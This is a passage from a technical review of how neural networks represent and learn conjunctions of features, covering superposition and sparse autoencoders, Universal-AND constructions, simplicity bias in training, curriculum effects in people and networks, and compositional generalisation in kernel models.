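Olah and colleagues also report circuits that combine more complex features, such as the eyes, snout, fur and tongue that make up a dog's head. But many units are harder to explain than the curve detectors. One late unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. If a unit that responds to five things connects to another that responds to five, the weight between them covers 25 possible pairs, and you can no longer tell from the weight which features are being combined.

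Olah and colleagues suspected that superposition was the cause. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the network with a tool developed for this problem, the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's list of responses, x, as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i,

where b is a constant, each d_i is a direction in the layer and f_i(x) is the strength of that direction for a given image. A penalty on the strengths keeps most of them at zero. In mixed3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many directions as there were units to describe.

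The ten curve detectors described in 2020 did not cover every orientation. Several of Gorton's directions were clearly tuned to the missing orientations when tested with the same kind of drawn curves. The network represented these curves as patterns across several units, so a search for individual curve detectors could not find them.

Another unit in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three directions: one for each kind of curve, and one that responded to both. When Gorton strengthened the penalty, the direction for both curves became weaker and the two single ones became stronger. This suggests that the unit contributes to two separate features, but the trend alone is not conclusive, because the penalty favours sparse descriptions and the sparsest one may not match how the next layer uses the unit.

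Gorton presents these cases as examples from an early study, not a systematic survey. The autoencoders also covered only one branch of each mixed layer, where a branch is a set of channels that share a filter size. In a later experiment on all the branches of mixed3b together, no direction lay entirely within the branch Gorton had first studied. Even the direction most concentrated in that branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Researchers who examine a single branch must therefore be missing some features.

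These findings are relevant to the dispute over whether to study units or directions. Adding the missing curves to the 2021 circuit would change the number of features counted in the layer, but not the circuit's basic operations. If a layer can have more features than units, it might also compute more conjunctions than it has units.

### How many conjunctions fit in one layer

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) made this question precise with the Universal-AND problem. A layer receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, of which at most s are 1 at once. For every pair of inputs, some weighted sum of the layer's outputs must differ from the pair's AND by less than a tolerated error ε.

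The obvious solution gives every pair its own unit, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is the threshold unit from the second section. That takes m(m − 1)/2 units, or 4,950 for 100 inputs. The construction of Hänni and colleagues needs far fewer units when m is large:

1. Connect each unit to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1, and subtract 1 from the sum. The unit is then active when at least two of its inputs are.
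2. To read the AND of a pair, average the outputs of all the units connected to both members of the pair.

Suppose 1,000 units each have a 20 per cent chance of connecting to any given input. About 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40 units connect to both red and circle. If only those two inputs are active, all 40 give 1, so their average is 1. If red and striped are active but circle is not, the average should be 0. But about 8 of the 40 units also connect to striped and give 1, while the rest give 0, so the average is about 0.2. A cut-off at 0.5 still gives the right answer.

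The method fails when too many inputs are active. When red and nine other inputs are active but circle is not, each of the 40 units receives an average of 1.8 from the other nine, so the result is about 1.8 when it should be 0. The method therefore needs sparse inputs, because each pair shares its units with many other pairs.

Larger layers reduce the error because their connections can be rarer. With 100,000 units and a 2 per cent chance of connection, there are still 40 units for each pair, but each extra active input adds only 0.02 to the average. In this example, a hundred times as many units cuts the error to a tenth. The general result has the same trade-off, with about four times as many units needed to halve the tolerated error.

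In their summary, Hänni and colleagues put the number of units needed at about m^(2/3), leaving out factors that grow only as powers of log m. For a million inputs, m^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with roughly 500 billion pairs. The individual theorems are more specific:

| Task | Growth in the number of units, leaving out powers of log m |
|---|---|
| One layer, each input arriving separately | None beyond the powers of log m |
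| One layer, inputs already in superposition | √m |
| Many layers, each computing on the last one's results | m^(2/3) |

In the many-layer case, the number of units also grows with s². Small errors would build up from layer to layer, so the construction includes extra layers that reduce them.

The omitted factors are large at practical sizes. In the simplest case, the proof requires a number of units proportional to log⁸ m / ε² for m inputs and error ε. If we set the unknown constant to 1 and use natural logarithms, 100 inputs would need about 200,000 units even before we divide by ε², about 40 times as many as one unit per pair. With an error of 1, which is too large to be useful, the construction would match one unit per pair at around 10,000 inputs. The proof uses deliberately conservative bounds, so smaller layers may well do better than it guarantees. It mainly implies that the number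 of units does not have to grow in proportion to the number of pairs.

More surprisingly, Hänni and colleagues also prove that every pairwise AND can be read from a wide enough layer with random weights, as long as few inputs are active. To read the AND of two inputs, one adds the outputs of units whose weights for those inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. The ReLU produces the necessary interactions without training. Taylor and Xu likewise measured some interaction between colour and form in untrained networks.

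If even a random layer contains a readable "red AND circle", finding one in a trained layer does not show that the network learned it or uses it. Hänni and colleagues give the same warning about features found by sparse autoencoders. There is stronger evidence that the network learned and uses the curve circuit, because Olah and colleagues also traced how later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors.

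### What training finds

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network on the Universal-AND problem to see which weights it would learn. The standard version had 100 inputs, exactly three of them active, and 1,000 ReLU units. Another set of trained weights computed the answers from those units' outputs. Newgas gave equal importance to cases where neither, one or both inputs in a pair were active, because otherwise the network could do well by always answering 0.

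Training produced dense connections, unlike the sparse ones in the construction. Every unit had a substantial weight for every input, and these weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fall into four groups, depending on the signs of their two weights. About three quarters of the weights are positive, so the groups contain roughly 56, 19, 19 and 6 per cent of the units. The table is based on Newgas's worked example, which adds a constant of 0.05 to each sum and ignores the other inputs. Its headings show the signs of the weights for the first and second inputs.

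| Active inputs | + + | + − | − + | − − | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction term | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |

The last column is four times the sum of the + + and − − columns minus the two mixed columns, and it equals the AND exactly.

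None of the four groups is AND-like. The largest, whose units have positive weights for both inputs, is purely additive in this example. The interaction between the inputs comes entirely from units with at least one negative weight, where the ReLU cuts off part of the sum. An experimenter who recorded these units one at a time would find no detector for the pair, although the layer as a whole detects it.

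The other active inputs add noise to these values, and the network reduces this noise by averaging over many units. Newgas estimates that the variance of the result grows as s²/d for the trained circuit, where d is the number of units, and as s/(√d log² m) for the sparse construction. The trained circuit should therefore be more accurate when few inputs are active and the layer is large. The comparison is loose at the size Newgas trained, because the construction's formula would connect each unit to about two thirds of the inputs, which is too many to be called sparse. Newgas also says parts of the analysis are approximations without rigorous proof.

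Networks learned the dense solution even when the layer had enough units to give each pair its own. One reason may be weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which is smaller when a computation is spread over many units. When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, some networks no longer learned this solution, especially in layers with no more units than inputs. Some of these learned to output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which gives 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 for the four input combinations, with no interaction between the inputs. In others, the first set of weights stayed at their random starting values and only the read-out weights changed.

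Random starting weights can still be useful. In another test, Newgas froze the first layer at its random starting values, and the trained read-out followed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights reduced the error only by a constant factor, and Newgas doubts that they would appear in this pure form outside toy models. More generally, training need not create a separate unit, or even a small separate group of units, for each conjunction.

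### Reading a formula from the weights

The weights were easier to read in another set of small networks, which Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained to compute particular logical formulas (*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, 2025). One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and one output. Its inputs were divided into eight pairs, and it had to output yes if both inputs in any pair were active.

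The researchers looked at the signs of the weights and found that the two members of a pair had almost identical weights to the hidden units that raised the output. For example, inputs 3 and 11, which formed a pair, both had positive weights to the same six units, while inputs 3 and 4, which were not a pair, shared only two. The units that raised the output also subtracted a constant from their sums, so a correct pair brought six units above the threshold together. Adler and colleagues call such a shared set of units a feature channel. Other hidden units lowered the output when only one member of a pair was active.

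Paired inputs have similar weights, so one can recover the formula without running the network. Adler and colleagues ignored the signs of the weights and matched each input with the input whose weights correlated best with its own. When the network had seen enough examples to learn the formula well, this method almost always recovered every pair.

Sixteen units were enough to give each of the eight pairs its own unit, but training again produced overlapping codes. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is because training can find many more overlapping solutions than non-overlapping ones. Overlap therefore doesn't prove that a layer has too few units.

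On a harder task, training errors began to appear when the number of conjunctions reached the number of hidden units. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units, and the formula contained between 2 and 64 conjunctions of four inputs each. The difficulty of the task may explain why these results look much worse than those for universal AND. Between four and six of the 32 inputs were active in each example, and every negative example had three of the four inputs of some conjunction active.

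Adler and colleagues explain the limit by counting positive weights. About half of the hidden units raise the output, and about half of their weights are positive. With j hidden units and ℓ inputs, that makes jℓ/4 useful weights. A unit needs four of them to code one conjunction, so k conjunctions can have an average of about

jℓ / 16k

coding units each. Errors began when the actual average fell to between 1.5 and 2. With 32 inputs, the formula gives exactly 2 when j = k. The match between conjunctions and hidden units may therefore be an accident of using 32 inputs, because with 64 the formula would give 2 for twice as many conjunctions. Adler and colleagues did not vary the number of inputs in this experiment.

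### From small networks to convolutional ones

Newgas used small, fully connected networks, as did Adler and colleagues. The task closest to vision was a one-dimensional one by Adler and colleagues, in which a network received a row of 128 zeros and ones and had to detect four consecutive ones. The network had 128 hidden units and reached 99 per cent accuracy on new examples, all of which had their ones within a stretch of eight positions.

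The network learned channels for the possible locations of the pattern. On average, about 13 hidden units coded each location, and any two locations shared between two and three units. All the coding units had negative constants, as AND-like units should. In over 92 per cent of cases, Adler and colleagues could tell from these codes alone whether the pattern was present, and in 83 per cent they identified every location correctly. The original network was more accurate at detecting the pattern, so the codes captured much but not all of its computation.

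A convolutional network could solve the same task with one filter. Four weights of 1 and a constant of −3 give an output of 1 for four consecutive ones and 0 otherwise, and max pooling over the 125 possible locations then gives the answer. The fully connected network had to learn a separate code for every location. A convolutional layer is therefore limited mainly by its number of channels, since each channel applies the same weights at every location.

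A unit with a 3 by 3 window over 256 channels receives 2,304 inputs, which form more than 2.6 million pairs. Most of these conjunctions are probably useless for recognising objects, so a trained layer does not need to represent them all equally well. The inputs are also graded instead of binary, and neighbouring ones are correlated because edges and textures continue from one place to the next. The noise estimates of Hänni and colleagues and of Newgas hold only if interference from different inputs is largely independent, so correlated inputs could make errors add up instead of averaging out.

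It is also unclear whether features in a trained layer are sparse enough for a circuit like Newgas's to work. Unit 379 was active in about 11 per cent of cases. If 256 channels were each active that often, about 28 would be active at any one position, whereas Newgas's circuit began to break down at ten out of 100. This comparison is rough because the features in a layer may be sparser than its units. A useful test would be to measure how many features are active at once in a trained convolutional layer, then check which of their pairwise ANDs can be read more accurately than from a random layer of the same size. Removing those interactions and measuring the effect on classification would then show which of these conjunctions the network uses.

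## How do simple training images bias which combinations a network learns?

The small networks that Newgas and Adler's group trained learned conjunctions because their tasks required them. Networks can often label a collection of images with fewer conjunctions. If every tomato in a training set is red and nothing else is, a network can label all the images correctly from colour alone, so combining colour with shape would not improve its score.

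Training on simple images could change which features a network learns, how strongly its layers represent them, or whether its units combine them additively. Experiments with images mainly provide evidence about the first two. Most of the evidence on additive combination comes from networks whose inputs were short lists of numbers.

### Why a single feature tends to come first

Suppose a training set contains only red circles, labeled 1, and green squares, labeled 0. A unit that responds to red fits these labels. So does a unit that responds to circles, a sum of the two, or an AND of the two. These solutions differ only on red squares and green circles, which are not in the training set. Calculating the interaction between color and shape requires the responses to all four combinations, but the labels specify only two, so they don't determine the interaction. Which solution the network learns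 then depends on how training changes its weights.

The standard method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, set out the mathematics for networks with two layers of weights and no ReLUs. If the weights start very small, the network's use of a pattern in the inputs grows along an S-shaped curve,

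a(t) = (s/d) / [1 − (1 − s/(d a₀)) e^(−2st/τ)].

Here s is the strength of the association between the pattern and the labels, d is how much the inputs vary along the pattern, a₀ is the starting value and τ sets the time scale. The curve reaches half its final height at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/(d a₀) − 1).

With d = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a pattern with s = 1 reaches that point at 3.5τ, one with s = 0.5 at 6.2τ, and one with s = 0.25 at 11τ, so halving the strength of an association nearly doubles the time it takes to learn. Rubruck and colleagues also found an earlier, even simpler stage, in which networks that add a trainable constant to their sums give every input the average label. They proved this for networks without ReLUs and observed it in convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits.

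The formula treats each pattern as if it were learned independently, but when two features predict the same label, learning one leaves less error for the other to reduce. In a classifier that outputs a probability, the update to a weight is proportional to the gap between that probability and the correct answer. The output starts at 0.5, a gap of 0.5. Once colour has brought the output to 0.99, the gap is 0.01, so the updates for shape are a fiftieth of their initial size.

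Conjunctions usually start at a disadvantage because two thirds of the variance of a perfect AND is additive, so a network can capture most of it by learning colour and shape separately. A network can't do this with an exclusive-or, because neither feature alone is associated with the label.

### When a conjunction is learned instead

A network can nevertheless learn a conjunction when a single feature would be enough, if that feature is faint enough. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) calculated how faint it must be. Their example has three abstract inputs, which we can call colour, shape and brightness. Red squares and green circles belong to one class, and red circles and green squares to the other. Colour and shape are each either 1 or −1. Brightness is Δ for every member of the first class and −Δ for every member of the second. The network can therefore tell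 the classes apart using either brightness alone or the exclusive-or of colour and shape.

Because a ReLU either passes a sum or blocks it, their theory can describe a ReLU network as a set of linear pathways, each of which is on for some inputs and off for others. The learning of linear pathways is much easier to solve. The solution assumes that:

- the directions along which the inputs vary are also the directions that predict the outputs;
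- the weights line up with these directions, as they tend to do when training starts from small values;
- the researcher already knows which inputs switch each pathway on.

Copying the on-off pattern of every unit in the ReLU network always gives a suitable set of switches, but this would explain nothing. Jarvis and colleagues therefore look for a few pathways that reproduce the whole network's learning.

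In the example, how fast a pathway learns depends on how strongly inputs and labels are associated among the images that switch it on. A pathway for the whole first class is on for red squares and green circles. Their colours and shapes cancel, which leaves only brightness. The strength of the association, averaged over all four kinds of image, is 2Δ/4, or Δ/2. For a pathway that is on only for red squares, nothing cancels, so the strength is the length of one input divided by four, √(2 + Δ²)/4.

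| Brightness Δ | Pathway for a whole class | Pathway for one combination | Faster solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | Conjunction |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | Conjunction |
| 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Equal |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Brightness |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.52 | Brightness |

The two strengths are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82, which is the crossover Jarvis and colleagues report. They simulated ReLU networks with 128 hidden units at several values of Δ, and the error followed the curve of whichever solution was faster. At Δ = 0.5, a network could score perfectly using brightness alone, but the theory predicts that it will learn a separate pathway for each combination of colour and shape.

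Gradient descent favours whatever reduces the error fastest, which is often, but not always, the simplest feature. Training on coloured shapes against a plain background probably favours colour alone over a combination of colour and shape, because a flat, saturated colour changes many pixels in the same way.

### The neglected half of the image

In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. According to Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), all the networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference to their predictions. Larger networks, standard regularisation, training on adversarial images and combining several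 networks did not change this.

These images cleanly test which feature a network learns, but they provide little evidence about conjunctions. Like the set of red circles and green squares, they include only two of the four possible combinations. No label depends on the combination of digit and vehicle, so a network that used both halves could just add the evidence from each.

Yunis returned to the same images to see whether a network could be forced to use the photograph. He used a fully connected network with four layers and 256 units in each hidden layer, and trained it repeatedly:

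1. Train the network on the images until it fits them.
2. In every layer except the last, find the three input directions that the weights amplify most.
3. Reset the network and train it again, removing any part of the weights and their updates that lies along the directions collected so far.
4. Add the new network's three strongest directions to the collection and repeat, for up to 50 rounds.

After each round, he swapped the digits or the vehicles in test images while keeping the labels. In early rounds, swapping the digits produced errors on nearly every image, and swapping the vehicles had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles raised the error above 60 per cent, while swapping the digits had little effect. The error on unaltered test images also rose, since cars and trucks are harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1.

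The weights suggest why the later networks changed. In the first round, the strongest directions in the first layer detected digits. As Yunis blocked these directions, the network used finer and finer details of the digits, and it used the vehicles only when few of those details were left. The procedure therefore replaced one feature with another instead of teaching the network to combine them.

Networks that neglected the vehicle in their predictions still held some information about it. Yunis trained a linear classifier to identify the vehicle from the middle layers of five networks. It was right 65.1 per cent of the time for early rounds and 69.3 per cent for late ones, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Yunis calls the later figure significantly higher, but its uncertainty of 3.9 points is almost as large as the difference.

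The procedure has yet to show a clear benefit in a convolutional network. Yunis applied a version of it to ResNet-18, trained on photographs, and tested how well its features transferred to another set of classes. A group of these networks reached 30.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 29.8 per cent for a group of networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

### Equally accurate features, unequally represented

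A network may learn two features equally well and still represent one much more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They generated images of objects whose colour, shape and texture varied independently, and trained networks to name all three, with a separate output for each so that a network couldn't rely on one feature and ignore the others. They then measured how much of the variance in a layer's responses each feature explained.

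In plain convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance at the final pooling layer, averaged over 32 training runs with different random seeds. This bias towards colour was weaker in the layer just before the outputs. In residual networks, whose shortcut connections add a block's input to its output, shape explained the most variance. Both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest, so ease of learning doesn't determine how strongly a network represents a feature. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that shortcut connections may favour features that require information from a large area, as shape does, but they did not find such a shift in fully connected networks with shortcuts.

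The shape bias also depended on the task. In another experiment, each image contained three objects, and the network had to name the properties of one and report whether the properties of the other two were the same or different. In this task, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Follow-up tests suggested that the extra objects and having only two labels for each feature both contributed to the reversal.

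Deciding whether two objects have the same colour requires an interaction between their colours, because neither colour alone gives the answer. At the final pooling layer of both kinds of network, these relations explained less variance than the properties of the single object did. This is some evidence that convolutional networks represent interactions weakly even when the task requires them, but most of the differences had faded by the layer before the outputs.

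The single-object experiment does not show whether units combined colour and shape additively. Lampinen and colleagues scored each feature separately, so the unexplained variance would include any interaction between the two, along with the effects of every other difference between the images.

The imbalance was larger in a fully connected network with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. One output had to copy a single input. Another had to report whether the number of active inputs among four others was odd or even, which is a pure interaction because any three of the four inputs give no information about the answer. The network learned both tasks perfectly, but the copied input dominated the last hidden layer. The variance due to the copied input kept growing even after the network had mastered copying, while it was still learning the odd-or-even task.

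Training on the harder task first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining difference arose because a network can compute an interaction in several ways. For example, it can build an exclusive-or from "either" and "not both", or from "first only" and "second only". These intermediate results may take up more variance than the final answer. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the harder task first and also counted the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four inputs.

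In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the group argued from these results that the strength of a feature's representation is a poor guide to its importance in the computation. The easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5 per cent, although the network needed each for exactly one output.

For example, suppose one unit outputs 10 for red and 0 for green, and another outputs 1 for a red circle and 0 for anything else. If each is active for half the images in a test set, the colour unit accounts for 99 per cent of their combined variance. The next layer can still use both equally by giving the conjunction unit a weight ten times as large. Lampinen and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2024. By shifting the hidden responses along the direction for the hard feature, they could reverse the network's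 answer about that feature on every test item without changing its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than reversing the easy answer did.

The argument applies to representational similarity analysis, the family of methods that Taylor and Xu used. Lampinen and colleagues compared a network trained on both an easy and a hard task with networks trained on only one of them. The responses of the network trained on both looked very similar to those of the easy-task network and very different from those of the hard-task network. Similarly, a layer could contain conjunctions of colour and form that later layers rely on but that barely change the distances between colours. The high correlations that Taylor and Xu found in early layers do not rule this out, and the size of the later decline does not measure how much the network uses the interaction.

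Strength still matters because it can bias what is learned next. In the 2024 study, the team trained new classifiers on the hidden responses of their fully connected networks, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both predicted it reliably, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature. A network trained first on simple images could bias later learning in the same way, even if it had also learned the complex features.

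### Why hidden units come to mix features

The theory of ReLU networks also offers a reason why units mix features when separate units would also work. Jarvis and colleagues trained a network to output an object's properties from the object's identity and one of three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context, but others were correct in only one, so the network had to combine object and context nonlinearly.

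The ReLU network learned as if each of its context-specific pathways was on in two of the three contexts, rather than using a separate pathway for each context. A pathway shared by two contexts learns from twice as many examples as a pathway for one, so it can reduce the error sooner. It also produces properties that are wrong for the current context, which the other pathways learn to cancel. Jarvis and colleagues proved that, for this task, no other set of pathways in their framework matches the ReLU network's learning. Adding contexts or hidden layers increased this sharing.

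A unit in such a pathway might respond to an object in two contexts but not in the third. Its response to the object depends on the context, so it has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Jarvis and colleagues call the pattern "structured" because the network reuses the same few pathways, unlike the mixtures produced by random weights.

Taylor and Xu found that colour coding comes to depend on form even in a network trained on stylised photographs with random colours. Units that serve many kinds of object may mix in colour because sharing speeds up learning, but Jarvis and colleagues' theory does not predict that an unnecessary interaction will appear. It explains why an interaction takes a shared form when the task requires one. Context determined the correct answer in their task, whereas colour was useless for naming the stylised photographs. Their inputs were also lists with one entry for each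 object and context, which have none of the overlap between real images.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions

When the training examples include exceptions to a single-feature rule, the order of the examples can decide whether a network learns how features interact. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked people to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs varied in wing shape, body pattern and antennae, with two versions of each. One of these features gave the correct answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions.

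If a single feature classifies six of the eight bugs correctly, the two exceptions do not necessarily require a conjunction of features. For example, any single feature also classifies six bugs correctly under a majority rule, where a bug is good if it has at least two of the three features. The table compares this rule with the one Rubruck and colleagues used, in which feature 2 decides the category except when feature 1 is present and feature 3 is absent. Which category is called good is arbitrary.

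| Other features present | Exceptions: feature 2 absent | Exceptions: feature 2 present | Majority: feature 2 absent | Majority: feature 2 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bad | Good | Bad | Bad |
| 3 only | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |
| 1 and 3 | Bad | Good | Good | Good |
| 1 only | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

A weighted sum can solve the majority rule by counting the features and using a threshold of 1.5, but no weighted sum can solve the rule with exceptions. Adding feature 2 turns a bad bug into a good one in the first three rows, which requires a positive weight, but it turns a good bug into a bad one in the last row, which requires a negative weight. The exceptions, as Rubruck and colleagues define them, therefore make an interaction necessary, even though they describe their bugs as having a "family-resemblance structure", which sounds like the majority rule.

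The size of that interaction helps explain why the exceptions are hard. If good and bad are coded as 1 and −1, feature 2 alone explains a quarter of the variance in the labels, features 1 and 3 alone explain none, and interactions explain the other three quarters. A learner that starts with the strongest single association will therefore find feature 2 and get both exceptions wrong. Under the majority rule, the separate effects of the features explain three quarters of the variance and interactions explain only one quarter.

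The 207 participants each saw 240 bugs in five blocks, with feedback after every answer. A quarter of the bugs overall were exceptions in all three training orders. For one group, the share of exceptions rose from none in the first block to half in the last. For another it fell from half to none, and for the third it stayed at a quarter. Rubruck and colleagues also trained 207 networks, each on the exact sequence that one participant had seen. The networks had 32 ReLU units and received the three features as numbers, so they did not have to extract them from a picture.

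After training, everyone classified all eight bugs twice without feedback. The team then assigned each person and network to the strategy that best fitted the answers.

| Share of exceptions during training | People: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Constant | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
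| Falling | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

The people and networks also made similar mistakes while learning. When the share of exceptions stayed constant, people classified only 44 per cent of the exceptions correctly in the first block, significantly worse than guessing. All 63 networks in this condition went through a similar dip. One would expect this from learners that apply the rule to every bug.

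Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and internal noise to fit the human learning curves, which makes the match with people less impressive. The benefit of a rising share depends less on these settings, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise that they tried.

Recent examples also influenced the final test results, since the last block contained 24 exceptions in the rising order and none in the falling one. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network an extra block with the usual quarter of exceptions, the disadvantage of the falling order disappeared. The rising order kept an advantage of 4 percentage points on exceptions, down from 6.3. The human participants had no extra block, so recency may explain much of the difference between their groups.

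Starting with simple examples did no lasting harm when enough exceptions followed. In the rising order, the networks' accuracy on exceptions first fell to about 22 per cent but still finished highest. The digit-and-vehicle images are different because the digit matches the label in every training example, so further training produces no error that would push the network to use the photograph.

A second experiment tested whether earlier training on a simple task makes interactions harder to learn. Before learning the rule with exceptions, 1,027 new participants and their matched networks sorted other bugs. The correct category depended on one feature for some and on an exclusive-or of two features for the rest. Rubruck and colleagues then measured roughly how many dimensions the networks' hidden responses to the eight bugs occupied, and found 1.09 after the single-feature task and 2.93 after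 the exclusive-or.

When the later task had a constant share of exceptions, the networks first trained on a single feature ended with slightly lower accuracy on exceptions than those first trained on exclusive-or, at 70.8 against 73.8 per cent. A rising share of exceptions helped the single-feature networks more, by 5.1 percentage points in the final test compared with 1.8 for the exclusive-or networks. When the team repeated the experiment with the hidden weights frozen at random values, the rising share helped both groups almost equally, by about 11 points. This suggests that the difference between the groups came from how the earlier training changed the hidden layer, not from changes in the output weights alone.

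People showed a similar pattern. The rising order increased the share who used the rule and its exceptions in the final training block from 41.7 to 78.8 per cent after the single-feature task, and from 51.4 to 73.4 per cent after the exclusive-or task.

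## When does a network handle combinations it has not seen?

The people and networks that learned to sort bugs saw all eight kinds during training. Training sets of photographs are much less complete. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that most adjective-noun pairs were missing from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and that plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" occurred rarely or never. A network's ability to respond correctly to new combinations of familiar feature values is called compositional generalisation.

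### Predicting the fourth cell

Suppose a network has learned to output 1 for a green square, 3 for a red square and 4 for a green circle. Its output for a red circle depends on how it combines colour and shape:

- **Adding.** Changing green to red adds 2 for any shape, so the output is 4 + 2 = 6.
- **Multiplying.** Changing green to red triples the output for any shape, so the output is 4 × 3 = 12.
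- **Storing conjunctions.** The network has one AND-like unit for each combination and adds up their outputs, with weights that start at 0. Training sets three of these weights to 1, 3 and 4. A red circle activates only the fourth unit, whose weight is still 0, so the output is 0.

All three networks fit the training examples perfectly, but they differ in how many examples they need. With ten colours and ten shapes, an additive network can produce all 100 correct outputs after training on 19 combinations, such as every shape in red and a circle in every colour. A network that stores conjunctions needs all 100, because red and green circles activate different units, so training on one doesn't change the output for the other. A network with coarser conjunctive units, each of which responds to several combinations, can need fewer. O'Reilly and Busby's network used such units and generalised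 well to familiar objects in untrained locations.

### What a fixed layer allows

Most layers probably mix additive and conjunctive coding. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out how a network generalises from such a mixture. In their models, the hidden layers stay fixed and gradient descent trains only the readout, a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Real networks behave approximately like this if they are very wide or start with large weights, because training then barely changes their hidden layers.

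The output of such a model for an object z is

f(z) = Σ_i a_i K(z, z_i),

where z_i is the i-th training object and a_i is a number that training sets for it. K, the kernel, measures how similar the hidden layer's responses to two objects are. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that this similarity depends only on how many feature values the objects share. It is K0 if they share neither colour nor shape, K1 if they share one of them, and K2 if they share both. A list with one input for each colour and one for each shape meets this condition, and so does a very wide layer of random weights that receives the list.

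The core of their proof is to split the similarity into parts. Two objects always have a similarity of at least K0. Sharing a colour adds K1 − K0, sharing a shape adds the same amount, and sharing both adds a further K2 − 2K1 + K0. The output for an object of colour a and shape b is therefore the sum of four terms:

1. K0 times the sum of a_i over all training objects;
2. K1 − K0 times the sum over training objects of colour a;
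3. K1 − K0 times the sum over training objects of shape b;
4. K2 − 2K1 + K0 times the sum over training objects with both.

Term 1 is a constant, term 2 depends only on the colour and term 3 only on the shape. Term 4 lets the model fit any labels for the combinations in its training set. But for a new combination, no training object has both the colour and the shape, so term 4 is zero and the output is additive.

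With more than two features, the model can also use partial combinations that occurred in training. If it was trained on large red squares but not large red circles, its output for a large red circle may include a contribution for "large and red". Lippl and Stachenfeld call this rule conjunction-wise additivity.

An additive model cannot extend a multiplicative rule to new pairs, however many examples of the rule it has learned. It can extend an AND if the task is only to answer yes or no, because the sum only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. To do this, it needs examples from which it can learn the value of each feature. If it is trained on only three cells of a two-by-two table and the answer to each is no, it will also predict no for the fourth. It cannot extend an exclusive-or, even with a threshold.

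### Two ways to get an additive task wrong

Even when the correct rule is additive, the readout may rely partly on conjunctions. Gradient descent finds the readout weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the training data, and this sum is usually smaller when all the useful units contribute, including conjunctive ones. For a new combination, the conjunctive units that the readout relied on during training are inactive, so their contribution to the output is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

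The red circle shows how large the leak can be. Let s = (K1 − K0)/(K2 − K0), which measures how strongly the layer codes each single feature, and let K0 be 0. The conjunctions' share of the code is then 1 − 2s. Solving for the readout that fits the outputs 1, 3 and 4 gives a prediction for the red circle of

(7s − 2s²) / (1 − 2s²).

| Conjunctions' share of the code | s | Predicted output for the red circle |
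|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A conjunctive share of only 20 per cent lowers the prediction from 6 to 3.6. Additional training combinations reduce the loss. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's main example, the model has to add two symbols that stand for numbers from −4 to 4. If training covers every pair that contains one of p chosen numbers, and those numbers average zero, the model multiplies the correct sum of every new pair by

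m = ps / (1 + (p − 2)s).

With s = 0.4 and only pairs that contain 0, m is 0.67, so the model's answer to 3 + 4 is about 4.7. With four chosen numbers, m rises to 0.89.

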